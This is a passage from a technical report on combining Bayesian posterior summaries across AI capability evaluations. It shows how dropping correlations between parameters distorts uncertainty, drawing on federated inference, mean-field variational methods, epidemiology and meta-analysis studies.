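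Brand, Ounsley and colleagues (2019), in *Cumulative Science via Bayesian Posterior Passing*, tested the chain on simulated psychology experiments modelled on research into stereotype threat, the idea that reminding people of a negative stereotype about their group lowers their performance. More than 100 published studies had not settled whether the effect exists. Each simulation drew on a population of a million people and ran 60 experiments in sequence, each with 80 participants who attempted 25 questions apiece. Brand and colleagues tried five effect sizes, including zero, and five levels of variation between individuals, repeating every combination 20 times.

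They deliberately used a crude method to pass results from one analysis to the next. From each experiment, they passed on only the mean and precision of the effect in question, which they treated as normally distributed. The next analysis started with nearly flat priors on all its other parameters. The benchmark was a single analysis of all 60 datasets together.

The chain did almost as well as the benchmark. When there was no true effect, it ended with a false positive in 2 of 100 simulations, compared with 1 in 100 for the combined analysis. Analysing each experiment on its own gave false positives about 5% of the time and didn't become more accurate as the series went on. The chain reached the right effect size within 10 to 15 experiments. In one series, an unrepresentative dataset produced a false positive under every method, but the chain had recovered by the end of the series.

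This is encouraging for summaries that omit correlations, but the test was easy because all 60 experiments had the same design. When designs match, the precision each experiment contributes to one parameter, after allowing for the others, adds up to very nearly what the combined analysis would find. Developers whose tasks differ in difficulty can't rely on this. The simulated experiments also shared a correct statistical model, and every result entered the chain. Brand and colleagues acknowledge that passing posteriors on could make publication bias worse if researchers contributed only their positive findings, and an AI developer might similarly be tempted to contribute only reassuring results.

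For studies that differ, they suggest widening the passed-on distribution so that it has less influence. Their example drastically raises the standard deviation, from 0.8 to 8. This divides the precision by 100, so A's 40 runs would count for less than half a run. Doubling the standard deviation would leave them worth about ten runs.

### Bayesian Federated Inference

The hub has been tried on real medical records. *Bayesian Federated Inference for estimating Statistical Models based on Non-shared Multicenter Data* (Jonker, Pazira and Coolen, 2024) describes a method (BFI) for hospitals that have too few patients to fit a model alone and can't easily share records. Each hospital fits the same regression model once, then sends the hub the parameter values at the peak of its posterior and a curvature matrix, which describes how steeply the log posterior falls away from the peak in each direction.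 For a Gaussian posterior, this is the precision matrix. The hub adds the matrices, corrects for the priors and uses the matrices to weight the estimates. Standard federated learning instead sends parameters back and forth many times.

In their 2025 paper, Jonker and colleagues proved that this loses nothing when the datasets are very large, even if some parameters differ between hospitals. With small datasets, the posteriors may not be close enough to bell-shaped. The 2024 paper measured the effect on 371 trauma patients, using a model that predicted death from age, sex, severity of injury and level of consciousness. The researchers repeatedly split the patients at random into three groups of 49, 106 and 216, or nine groups of about 40, and compared BFI with an analysis of all 371 patients. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two methods. The coefficient shown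 is for level of consciousness, and its standard deviation in the full analysis was between 0.21 and 0.24.

| Groups | Standard deviation of the prior | Gap in the coefficient | Gap in the predicted chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.14 | 1.3 points |
| 3 | 10 | 0.17 | 1.6 points |
| 9 | 1 | 0.23 | 2.1 points |
| 9 | 3.2 | 0.38 | 3.3 points |
| 9 | 10 | 0.56 | 5.4 points |

With nine groups and the weakest prior, the gap in the coefficient was more than twice its standard deviation. Stronger priors narrowed the gap, but they also pull every estimate towards zero, so better agreement with the full analysis doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer. The predictions were less affected than the coefficient. Jonker and colleagues conclude that hardly any information is lost, which is fair for the predictions with three groups but understates the loss for the coefficient with nine.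 A developer that fits a success curve to 40 tasks is closer to the nine-group case.

Pazira (2026) repeated the comparison in *BFI*, which describes the accompanying software, with the patients in their original hospital groups. The coefficient for consciousness was −1.74 with BFI and −2.00 with all the data. BFI's standard deviation was 0.25, close to the 0.24 from the full data, so the discrepancy could not be detected from BFI's output. In a second check, which used simulated records of 1,000 nurses spread at random over 25 hospitals, the BFI coefficients were all within one standard deviation of the full-data ones, but BFI's standard deviations were 7% to 9% too small.

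The software matches parameters by name when hospitals list them in different orders. The hospitals have to make sure beforehand that parameters with the same name mean the same thing, and Pazira suggests that a coordinator send everyone the same analysis code. AI developers would need a similar protocol to specify the units of task time, how to score a run and how to treat repeated attempts.

### When the posterior is a set of random draws

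Many models have no formula for the posterior, so the software produces thousands of random draws from it, each a complete set of parameter values. The draws are enough to calculate means, intervals and correlations, but the next developer needs a prior that gives a probability density for any values it might try in its own analysis, including values missing from the draws.

The simplest solution is to fit a normal distribution with the same means and covariance matrix as the draws. The number of draws is rarely a problem, since a thousand independent draws determine a standard deviation to within about 2%, but the shape of the distribution can be. In an example from Brand and colleagues, 50,000 draws were all positive and skewed. A normal distribution fitted to them gave some probability to impossible negative values, while a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values, fitted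 almost perfectly. Changing the scale often helps too. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, but their log-odds can take any value and are usually closer to normally distributed.

A more flexible method places a small bell curve on every draw and uses the average of these curves as the prior. Bob Carpenter, a developer of statistical software, tried this in a 2025 blog post about a paper by Chenyang Zhong and colleagues, in which the data were private but the draws could be shared. With 10,000 draws as the prior, the second analysis took 35 seconds, while the first took 2. He was unsure how wide to make the small curves. Wider curves leave the prior's mean unchanged but weaken the earlier evidence. The method also works less well with more parameters. Zhong's paper covers 6 to 20 parameters, and one reader of the post doubted that even the best variants would be useful beyond about 50.

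Blomstedt and colleagues combine the two approaches. They fit a simple distribution to the draws, run the pooled analysis with it, and then reweight the results according to how far the simple distribution was from the real one. The weights become unstable if the fit is poor or if there are many studies or parameters.

For a model with ten parameters, 10,000 draws contain 100,000 numbers. The means and covariance matrix require 65 numbers, and the means and standard deviations alone require 20.

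## How much is lost when the correlations are dropped?

For a model with ten parameters, the shorter summary leaves out 45 correlations. Depending on what the receiver wants to estimate, they may not need these correlations, or the correlations may contain nearly all of the useful evidence. The AI examples below use invented numbers and assume normal posteriors.

### Why the error can go either way

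Suppose two parameters have the same standard deviation σ and a posterior correlation r. Then:

variance of their sum = 2σ²(1 + r)

variance of their difference = 2σ²(1 − r)

A receiver with only the marginals will usually treat the parameters as independent, which sets r to zero and gives a variance of 2σ² for both the sum and the difference. This multiplies the variance of the sum by 1/(1 + r) and the variance of the difference by 1/(1 − r). If r is positive, the sum looks more certain than it is and the difference looks less certain. If r is negative, as in the grader example, the sum looks less certain than it is and the difference looks more certain.

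Suppose a developer estimates one model's 50% points for web hacking and for reverse engineering, and the same experts time both sets of tasks. If those experts happen to be fast, both 50% points come out too low, so the errors are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation of the average of the two 50% points is 1.3 times what one would calculate from the marginals by assuming independence. That assumption also nearly doubles the calculated standard deviation of the gap between them, which could hide a real difference between the two skills.

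Dropping the correlations can understate the variance of a combination of parameters only by a limited factor, but can overstate it by any factor. *Covering Unknown Correlations in Bayesian Priors by Inflating Uncertainties* (Koch, 2025) studies physics experiments that estimate overlapping quantities and whose errors have unknown correlations. Its bound implies that the true variance of a combination of n parameters is at most n times the variance computed from the marginals, or twice for two parameters. Overstatement has no such limit because the true variance of the difference approaches zero as r approaches 1, while the variance computed from the marginals stays the same.

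Nicholson, Niskanen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Independence* that a receiver who enters zero for an unknown correlation is treating it as known to be zero, which can produce confident but badly biased estimates. They tested five correlations between −0.99 and 0.99 in a two-parameter model that relates a bacterial population to the concentration of its food. They kept the parameters' prior means and standard deviations the same and updated each prior with the same seven noisy measurements. The results differed, especially when the measurements were noisier, and a correlation of 0.85 worked best. Priors with identical marginals can therefore lead to different conclusions from the same data. However, Nicholson and colleagues had placed both true values well above the prior means, which favours a positive correlation, so the example does not show that zero is usually a bad choice.

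### A success curve with and without its correlation

Suppose developer A tests a publicly available model and fits a success curve with *a* = 6 and *b* = 1. Their standard deviations are 1.2 and 0.2, and their correlation is 0.95. The curve crosses 50% at x = a/b = 6, or 64 minutes.

If *a* is too high by a small amount δa and *b* by δb, the 50% point is too high by about δa − 6δb doublings of task length. The slope's standard deviation of 0.2 therefore counts as 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, the same as that of *a*, and the error in the 50% point is an equally weighted difference:

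variance with the correlation = 1.44 + 1.44 − 2 × 0.95 × 1.44 = 0.144

variance without it = 1.44 + 1.44 = 2.88

The standard deviation of the 50% point is 0.38 doublings with the correlation and 1.70 without it. The 95% interval runs from about 38 to 107 minutes with the correlation and from about 6 to 640 minutes without it. A has measured the 50% point fairly well, but anyone who reads only the marginals would think A knew almost nothing about it.

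These intervals are approximate because the formula treats a/b as linear near its best estimate. An exact calculation gives 38 to 117 minutes with the correlation and 10 minutes to 31 hours without it.

A correlation of 0.95 is not unusual for a success curve. The most informative tasks are those near the 50% point, far from the one-minute mark that defines *a*, so a slope that is too steep makes *a* too high. If the tasks are evenly spread over the doublings and reach well beyond the 50% point on both sides, the correlation is approximately

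r = x₅₀ / √(x₅₀² + (1.81/b)²)

where x₅₀ is the 50% point in doublings from one minute. For this curve the formula gives 0.96. For the earlier curve with *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6 it gives 0.92. The result depends on the choice of one minute as the zero of the scale, so changing the parameters can reduce the correlation.

Readers can also mistake correlated errors for a fact about AI models. If several developers publish *a* and *b* for their models, estimation error alone will tend to make a high *a* appear with a high *b*. A reader without the correlations might conclude that models that do better on short tasks have steeper success curves. Weinberg (2012), in *Computational statistics using the Bayesian Inference Engine*, warns of a similar mistake in astronomy. Astronomers often look for a relationship between their best estimates of galaxies' sizes and of another property, although the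 errors in the two estimates may already be correlated in the direction they hope to find.

### Pooling with a second developer

Developer B now tests the same model on different tasks. B's data are as informative as A's and have the same correlation between *a* and *b*. Both developers' priors are too weak to matter.

B's data alone give the 50% point a precision of 1/0.144 = 6.94. If A sends its full posterior, it adds the same amount, which doubles the precision to 13.9. If A sends only its marginals, it adds 1/2.88 = 0.35, which raises the precision by only 5%, from 6.94 to 7.29.

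B's result for *a*, by contrast, is too precise. With two equally informative datasets, the lowest variance B could achieve is half the variance from one developer's data. The calculation with A's marginals gives 0.354 times that variance, so B would report a standard deviation of 0.71 when the best attainable is 0.85. This happens because B's own data link *a* and *b* so closely that information about *b* is also information about *a*. A's estimates of *a* and *b* come from the same runs and tend to be wrong together, but without the correlation, B counts them as two independent pieces of evidence about *a*.

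B's estimate of *a* would also be less accurate than the full-data estimate. Its actual error would have a standard deviation of 0.90, and its 95% interval would contain the true value about 88% of the time. B's report would therefore be overconfident about *a* while barely using A's evidence on the 50% point.

The central estimates change too. Suppose B's own data give *a* = 5.6 and *b* = 0.8, for a 50% point of 128 minutes. Full pooling averages the two developers' parameters to 5.8 and 0.9, for a 50% point of 87 minutes. Using A's marginals as the prior, B gets *a* = 6.11 and *b* = 0.89, for a 50% point of 116 minutes. The two combined results fall on opposite sides of a 100-minute capability threshold. B might also suspect a software error, because this estimate of *a* is higher than either developer's own.

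### A longer chain makes it worse

If B passes on its marginals to developer C, C starts from standard deviations that are too small and repeats the mistake when it adds its own data. The table continues the example for developers with equally informative data, each of whom receives only the previous developer's marginals.

| Developers in the chain | Precision of the 50% point, compared with one developer | Reported SD of *a* | Actual SD of the error in *a* | SD of *a* with full data | How often the 95% interval for *a* is right |
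|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 88% |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 79% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 61% |

Full data from five developers would make the 50% point five times as precise as one developer's data, but the chain makes it only about 1.5 times as precise. For *a*, the actual error shrinks as developers join, but the reported error shrinks much faster. By the third developer, the true variance of the error in *a* is 2.5 times the reported variance. This exceeds the factor of two from Koch's bound, which assumes that new data give the receiver little information about the parameters in the summary.

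A hub that receives only marginals makes a different error: it overstates the uncertainty in the 50% point. With A and B's data, it would average their estimates and report the correct standard deviation of 0.85 for *a*, because it has no data of its own linking *a* to *b*. But it would report a standard deviation of 1.2 doublings for the 50% point, when the true figure is 0.27. In this example its averages are as good as those from full pooling, but only because both developers' data have the same correlation and precision.

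Brand and colleagues' simulated chain worked so well partly because it passed on only one parameter, so no one could count the same evidence twice. If A sent only its estimate of *a*, B would get the correct standard deviation of 0.85 for *a*, but B's estimate of the 50% point would be only about 1% more precise.

### Two capability thresholds at once

Correlations matter again when a safeguard depends on two capabilities. Suppose a developer's safety framework calls for the strictest security only if a model can both find software flaws and act for long periods without help. For each capability, the evidence gives even odds that the model exceeds the threshold. If the posterior is normal with correlation r, the chance that it exceeds both is:

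1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π)

With the arcsine in radians, the true chance is 0.37 for r = 0.7 and 0.13 for r = −0.7. A receiver with only the marginals would calculate 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in either case.

Assuming independence underestimates the need for a safeguard triggered only by both capabilities together, and overestimates the need for one triggered by either. In the second case, the chance that the model exceeds at least one threshold is 0.63 for r = 0.7, but assuming independence gives 0.75.

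Medical researchers face the same question when a drug has to improve two outcomes. Yang and Kwiatkowski (2026), in *Bivariate Prior Specification for Bayesian Decision-Making in Early-Phase Clinical Trials*, simulated small trials in which the drug advanced only if the probability that it improved both outcomes was above 95%. With ten patients in each arm, a sceptical prior and a strong true effect, the drug advanced in 44% of trials when the outcomes were uncorrelated and 53% when their correlation was 0.6. When the drug had no effect on either outcome, it still advanced in 0.2% of trials without the correlation and 1.2% with it. The correlation clearly affected joint decisions, and its proportional effect was larger for these rare mistakes.

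### How much information is lost

A single number can measure how far the marginals are from the full posterior. For a normal posterior whose correlation matrix is R, the information lost is:

−½ ln det R

The correlation matrix R has ones on its diagonal and the correlations everywhere else. Its determinant, det R, is 1 when all the correlations are zero and approaches 0 as the parameters become more closely linked. For two parameters with correlation r, it is 1 − r². Dividing the loss by ln 2 converts it to bits. With two parameters, a loss of one bit means that dropping the correlations doubles the area of the smallest region containing, say, 95% of the probability.

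This table shows how the different kinds of error grow with the correlation between two equally weighted parameters.

| r | Variance of the difference multiplied by | Variance of the sum multiplied by | True chance of exceeding both thresholds (0.25 if independent) | Information lost, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
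| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1.20 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.68 |

When A drops its correlation of 0.95, it loses 1.7 bits. A second, equally informative dataset would halve the area of the region, a gain of one bit. Omitting that one number therefore loses more information than a second developer's full data would add.

The loss in bits does not show which conclusions are affected. It is the same for r = 0.95 and r = −0.95, but dropping the correlation understates the variance of the sum and overstates that of the difference in the first case, and does the reverse in the second. The loss is also the same whether the receiver wants to know *a*, for which A's marginals are exactly right, or the 50% point, for which they overstate the variance 20 times. It is a useful warning, but the receiver still has to check the effect on the quantity it cares about.

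Small correlations add up when there are many parameters. If all n parameters have the same pairwise correlation r, the determinant is (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹(1 + (n − 1)r). With ten parameters and r = 0.3, the loss is 1.4 bits, compared with 0.07 bits for a single pair. The true variance of the sum of the ten parameters is 3.7 times the value computed from the marginals alone. Koch has a similar concern about physics analyses that check the unknown correlations one at a time and ignore each one because its effect is small. The ignored correlations together may still make the final uncertainty too low.

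### True marginals and mean-field approximation

So far, the standard deviations in the summary have been correct for each parameter, but many fast Bayesian methods don't provide correct ones. Mean-field variational inference, for example, chooses the distribution closest to the posterior from a simpler family that contains only distributions without correlations. With the usual measure of closeness, the resulting standard deviations are too small.

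Margossian and Saul (2023) proved this for normal posteriors in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*. The mean-field variance of a parameter is the variance it would have if all the other parameters were known exactly. With two parameters, this is (1 − r²) times the true marginal variance. For A, the standard deviation of *a* falls from 1.2 to 0.37, and that of *b* from 0.2 to 0.06.

The table compares what B would get from A's full posterior, true marginals and mean-field approximation.

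| | Full posterior | True marginals | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's SD of *a* | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.37 |
| 95% interval for A's 50% point, in minutes | 38 to 107 | 6 to 640 | 31 to 131 |
| Gain in the precision of B's 50% point | 100% | 5% | 51% |
| B's reported SD of *a* | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Actual SD of the error in B's *a* | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.14 |

The mean-field summary gives a much better interval for the 50% point than the true marginals do, and provides half of the available gain in precision. But it makes B far too confident about *a*. B's 95% interval for *a* would contain the true value only about 40% of the time.

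Mean-field approximation underestimates uncertainty in some directions and overestimates it in others, although people often say that it underestimates uncertainty in general. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, found that in linear regression the approximation on average overestimates the variance of predictions for new cases that resemble the training data. In an extreme high-dimensional case, its predictive variance for such cases was no smaller than the prior's. They also proved that the ratio of approximate to true variance averages exactly 1 over the posterior's independent directions. In A's posterior, with *a* and *b* rescaled to equal standard deviations, the ratio is 1.95 for the difference and 0.05 for the sum.

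Their theorem about familiar cases applies to linear regression with normal errors and a prior that treats all parameters alike. In AI evaluations, a success curve is linear only on the log-odds scale and each run either succeeds or fails, so the result carries over only by analogy. It suggests that a mean-field summary would be too cautious about tasks like those the developer tested and overconfident about very different ones.

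A developer could create a mean-field summary by accident. If it sent only the diagonal of the precision matrix that Bayesian Federated Inference requires, the receiver would get mean-field variances by inverting those entries. *LR-GLM* (2019), a paper on regression with many variables, shows for two parameters that removing the off-diagonal terms before inverting the matrix makes the variances too low. To send true marginals, the developer has to invert the full matrix first and then take the diagonal.

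The central estimates are much less affected. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) proves that for simple models with few parameters and plenty of data, the approximation's central estimates are essentially as efficient as the standard ones, although its variances are too small. A developer might therefore find that its mean-field estimates agree well with its usual ones and not notice that the variances are wrong. In a chain, the receiver uses those variances to decide how much weight to give the estimates, so it can give even accurate estimates too much weight.

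No choice of standard deviations can fully make up for dropped correlations. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, proved that if a posterior has correlations, a summary without them can match at most one of three measures of its uncertainty. These are the variance of each parameter on its own, the precision of each parameter when the others are known, and the overall spread, measured by the determinant of the covariance matrix. The theorem does not require the posterior to be normal.

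True marginals match the first measure, which makes them the natural choice for a table of results. They always overstate the overall spread and understate at least one precision. In A's case, learning the exact value of *b* would reduce the standard deviation of *a* from 1.2 to 0.37, but a receiver who has only the marginals would leave it at 1.2.

The theory is a less reliable guide when the posterior isn't normal. Margossian and Saul tried a standard mean-field program on several real statistical models and found that it underestimated the variances of individual parameters on average but sometimes overestimated them. When the posterior had widely separated peaks, the program's approximation covered only one of them. A developer's posterior could look like this if two different explanations fitted its results equally well, such as a weak model with a lenient grader and a stronger model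 with a strict one.

### When the loss is small

Marginals are enough if the receiver wants one of the reported parameters and will not update it with data that link it to the others. In the example, anyone who only wants A's estimate of the model's log-odds on a one-minute task can read *a* and its standard deviation from the summary. A developer that knows which quantity will be compared with the capability threshold can report that quantity directly. But marginals are no longer guaranteed to be enough when someone uses several of them as a prior, as B's overconfidence about *a* showed.

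The loss is also small when one parameter contributes most of the uncertainty. If one of two parameters contributes ten times as much to the target's standard deviation as the other, dropping even a correlation of 0.95 changes that standard deviation by only about 10%. If the two are equally weighted, dropping a correlation of 0.1 changes the standard deviation of their sum or difference by about 5%. Dropping a correlation of 0.3 changes it by about 12% for the sum and 20% for the difference. When there are few parameters, these errors are probably smaller than other errors in most AI evaluations.

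Hierarchical models often produce larger correlations, because every developer's estimate depends on the same uncertain average. Suppose four developers each measure how much a set of tools raises their model's log-odds of success, with a standard error of 0.5, and the shared average is unknown. If the true gains have a standard deviation of τ = 1 across developers, the posterior correlation between any two developers' gains is only 0.06. It rises to 0.41 if τ is 0.3, and to 0.86 if τ is 0.1. When the true gains are more alike, pooling helps more, but a summary without correlations also leaves out more.

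Sharing only marginals does little harm if the receiver has much more data than the sender. If B had ten times as much data as A, full pooling would raise the precision of B's 50% point by 10%, and pooling with A's marginals would raise it by 0.5%. B's standard deviation for the 50% point would be only 5% wider than necessary, and its standard deviation for *a* would be 4% too narrow. However, B would gain little from A's data even with full pooling. The loss is largest when developers have similar amounts of evidence, which is when pooling is most useful.

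When Yang and Kwiatkowski changed the correlation in their prior from 0 to 0.6, the share of trials in which the drug advanced changed by at most 1.7 percentage points, even with ten patients per arm. They conclude that trial designers need not estimate this correlation. Their model estimates the correlation between outcomes from the trial's own data, so the value in the prior soon stops mattering. When B uses A's marginals as a fixed normal prior, however, nothing in B's analysis corrects the assumed correlation of zero. The trial result would apply to B only if B treated the correlation in A's estimates as unknown and had data that could reveal it, and B's own test runs generally don't provide such data.

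Finally, correlations matter less if most of the uncertainty comes from other sources. Before combining their results, the T2K and NOvA neutrino experiment teams checked the unknown correlations between their most important background parameters. According to Koch, they found that these correlations had little effect compared with the total uncertainty. AI evaluations also have large uncertainties that don't come from fitting the curve. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human task times could move the 50% points by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. If A's 50% point has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.2 doublings, its total standard deviation is 1.26 doublings with the correlation between *a* and *b* and 2.08 without it. Dropping the correlation then makes the standard deviation 1.65 times as large as it should be, compared with 4.5 times without the independent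 error.

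## What happened when pooling by summaries was compared with full data?

No known study has made this comparison with AI evaluations. The closest published test comes from epidemiology. Early in an outbreak, health authorities need to know the incubation period, the time from infection to first symptoms, because it determines how long exposed people should isolate. Each hospital or country has few cases and often can't share patient records. *Sequential Federated Analysis of Early Outbreak Data Applied to Incubation Period Estimation* (Busch-Moreno and Kraemer, 2026) tests two ways of pooling summaries against an analysis of all the records together.

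### Three diseases and three analyses

Busch-Moreno and Kraemer assumed that incubation periods follow a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities. It has two parameters, a shape and a rate. The mean incubation period is the shape divided by the rate. They used three datasets:

- simulated mpox, with 156 patients at six sites;
- H7N9 bird flu, with 395 real patients whom they split into nine artificial sites;
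- COVID-19, with 172 real patients from 23 countries, nine of which had a single patient each.

Patients rarely know exactly when they caught a disease, so most records give a range of possible incubation periods.

The full-data analysis fitted a single model to all the patients. In the chain, each site passed its posterior for the mean and standard deviation of the incubation period to the next site. That site used a multivariate normal approximation of the posterior, including the correlation, as its prior. In the meta-analysis, each site estimated its mean incubation period separately and sent only that estimate and its standard deviation to a hub, which fitted a hierarchical model. The table gives the estimated mean in days, with 90% intervals.

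| Dataset | Full data | Chain | Meta-analysis | Overlap of chain with full data | Overlap of meta-analysis with full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mpox (simulated) | 8.59 (8.08 to 9.19) | 9.27 (8.82 to 9.71) | 8.35 (6.25 to 10.45) | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| H7N9 | 3.40 (3.21 to 3.58) | 3.11 (2.80 to 3.43) | 3.51 (2.79 to 4.20) | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| COVID-19 | 6.19 (5.69 to 6.46) | 5.92 (5.60 to 6.25) | 6.28 (5.27 to 7.31) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

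The overlap coefficient is the area shared by two probability curves, ranging from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical curves. The values here are approximate and use the published average shape and rate from each analysis.

Both pooling methods came within 9% of the full-data mean every time. The overlap coefficients were also high, but they compare only the average curves. Two analyses could have an overlap of 1 even if one was ten times as uncertain as the other, so the coefficient can't detect errors in the uncertainty, which are the main harm from dropping correlations.

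The meta-analysis intervals are about two and a half to four times as wide as the full-data ones. Missing correlations can't explain this, because each site sent an estimate of only one parameter. In the supplement to a 2025 version of the paper, Busch-Moreno and Kraemer suggest that the hierarchical model probably had too many parameters for so few data points. The model also estimated each site's error instead of using the standard deviation the site reported.

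### What the correlations contained

The chain's published results show how much a reader would lose without the correlations. For mpox, the shape is 9.38 with a standard deviation of 1.07 (11%), and the rate is 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.12 (12%). If the shape and rate were independent, the relative error of their ratio, which is the mean, would be about 16%, or 1.5 days. The published standard deviation of the mean is only 0.27 days, because a shape that is too high almost always comes with a rate that is too high. The table repeats the calculation for the other two diseases.

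| Dataset | Shape (SD) | Rate (SD) | Published SD of the mean, in days | SD if shape and rate were independent | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mpox (simulated) | 9.38 (1.07) | 1.01 (0.12) | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.97 |
| H7N9 | 4.44 (0.44) | 1.44 (0.18) | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| COVID-19 | 4.03 (0.36) | 0.68 (0.06) | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

Dropping the correlation between shape and rate would multiply the variance of the mean by about 32 for mpox, 7 for H7N9 and 14 for COVID-19. A health authority that had only the separate summaries of shape and rate for mpox would calculate a 90% interval for the mean of 6.8 to 11.8 days, compared with 8.8 to 9.7 days from the chain.

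These correlations are close to the 0.95 assumed earlier for a success curve. The two problems have the same structure, since the mean incubation period and the 50% point are each a ratio of two parameters whose errors largely cancel in the ratio.

The chain passed on the mean and standard deviation of the incubation period, which are less closely linked than the shape and rate. The published tables imply correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 between the mean and standard deviation, so dropping these correlations would lose less information than dropping those between the shape and rate.

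### An earlier version in which the shorter summary did better

The first version of the study, *Bayesian Approaches to Collaborative Data Analysis with Strict Privacy Restrictions* (Busch-Moreno and Kraemer, 2024), included a chain that passed on only marginals. Each site sent a mean and standard deviation for every parameter, and the next site turned these into separate normal priors, truncated to exclude impossible values. The abstract describes this method as more stable and precise than the multivariate normal chain but unable to capture correlations. The table shows each method's estimate of the mean incubation period in days, with the standard deviation in brackets.

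| Dataset | Full data | Chain of marginals | Chain with correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 simulated cases | 9.06 (0.20) | 9.06 (0.18) | 9.01 (0.51) |
| H7N9, non-fatal cases | 3.20 (0.22) | 3.39 (0.19) | 3.09 (0.37) |
| H7N9, fatal cases | 3.61 (0.24) | 3.73 (0.22) | 3.40 (0.33) |
| COVID-19 | 5.81 (0.22) | 5.72 (0.12) | 5.16 (0.05) |

The chain of marginals usually came closer to the full-data analysis. The two chains differed in more than the correlations, so this result does not necessarily contradict the theory.

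In the simulated test, the chain of marginals passed on the mean incubation period and a shape parameter. For the negative binomial distribution used there, the errors in these two are uncorrelated in large samples, so there was almost no correlation to drop. The other chain split the mean into three parameters that can't be separated using one site's data. If those three had been independent, their published standard deviations would have given the mean an uncertainty of about 3.4 days. The correlations reduced this to 0.51 days, still two and a half times the full-data figure. Summarising the mean directly, without correlations, therefore worked better than summarising its three components with them.

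The chain with correlations also had technical problems. On the H7N9 data, it failed to converge until Busch-Moreno and Kraemer rescaled its priors using the previous site's means and standard deviations a second time. For COVID-19, it gave a standard deviation of 0.05 days, although the standard error would have been about 0.16 days even if all 172 incubation periods had been known exactly. The chain's standard deviation was therefore far too small, and its estimate was 13 of those standard deviations from the full-data result.

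The 2026 published version replaced the chain of marginals with the meta-analysis. Neither version compares the same chain with and without correlations, so neither isolates the effect of dropping them.

### Problems with the full-data benchmark

The full-data analysis in the 2026 paper is also a weak standard of comparison, because its priors are tight. For mpox, the prior for a site's shape is centred on 7 and, as the equations are printed, has a standard deviation of about 0.35. The posterior's standard deviation is 0.34, so the data hardly reduced the uncertainty. The chain's first site started with a prior standard deviation of 1, about three times as wide. Some of the gap between the chain and the full-data analysis must therefore come from the priors.

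The H7N9 results show the same pattern. With a prior for the shape centred on 3, the full-data estimate was 3.04, while the chain's estimate was 4.44. In the 2024 version, which used a much wider prior for the shape, the full-data estimates were 3.85 for non-fatal cases and 4.41 for fatal ones. Busch-Moreno and Kraemer acknowledge that the full-data estimates for H7N9 seem too certain and that the analysis may need less restrictive priors.

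A separate problem with the mpox simulation is that it shifted the data upward. Busch-Moreno and Kraemer drew incubation periods with a mean of 8 days and a standard deviation of 3, then added a day to both ends of every recorded range to avoid values near zero, so the models received data with a mean of about 9 days. Most of the ranges also extended further above the true value than below it, which would push the estimates up a little more.

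The chain's estimate of 9.27 is more than a day above the nominal mean of 8, and the paper describes it as inflated, but it is the most accurate of the three if the mean is taken to be 9. A gamma distribution with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3 has a shape of 9 and a rate of 1. The chain's estimates of shape and rate were 9.38 and 1.01, and the meta-analysis gave 9.04 and 1.04. The full-data analysis gave 7.55 and 0.88, close to the centres of its priors, which Busch-Moreno and Kraemer had set near the values used in the simulation.

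The chain also assumes that the incubation period has the same distribution everywhere, whereas the full-data model lets it vary between sites for mpox and COVID-19. In the COVID-19 chain, the 13 smallest sites had only 17 patients in total, but according to the supplement they raised the estimate. A difference from the full-data result could come from real variation between countries that the chain does not model.

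All three COVID-19 analyses may be overconfident, because the likelihood contains two terms for every patient, one for each end of the uncertain dates. This seems to count each patient twice. The chain's standard deviation is 0.20 days, which is below the 0.23 days that 172 exactly known incubation periods would give.

The study is reasonable evidence that pooling summaries can bring a central estimate close to the one from the full data, but much weaker evidence about the uncertainty around that estimate. The uncertainty matters more to a developer deciding whether its model might exceed a capability threshold.

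### Medical studies that never reported their correlations

Medical research provides far more evidence, since most papers publish only marginals. A trial might report how a treatment affects survival and how it affects relapse, each with a standard error. Both estimates come from the same patients, so their errors are correlated, which statisticians call within-study correlation. It also arises when one outcome includes another, as "death or disability" includes death, according to *Estimating within-study covariances in multivariate meta-analysis with multiple outcomes*.

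Multivariate meta-analysis combines several outcomes from many studies at once, which requires the within-study correlations between outcomes. Papers rarely report these correlations, as *Adjusting for Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis* (2026) points out, so analysts often have to approximate them. Analysts also estimate a between-study correlation, which describes how the true effects vary together across studies.

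Riley (2009), in *Multivariate meta-analysis*, used theory and simulations and found that ignoring the within-study correlation gave pooled estimates with larger errors and larger standard errors, on average. The harm was negligible only if the true effects varied much more between studies than the estimation errors did, or if the studies had nearly identical covariance matrices. Brand and colleagues' simulated chain nearly met the second condition.

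Jackson, Riley and White (2011), in *Multivariate meta-analysis*, combined 73 studies of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, to find out how well two tumour markers predict survival. The markers were high levels of a gene called MYCN and a deletion on chromosome 1. None of the within-study correlations were known, so they repeated the analysis with every correlation set to 0, then 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95. The table shows the results for 0 and 0.95. The effects are log hazard ratios, with standard errors in brackets, and higher effects mean the marker predicts a worse outcome.

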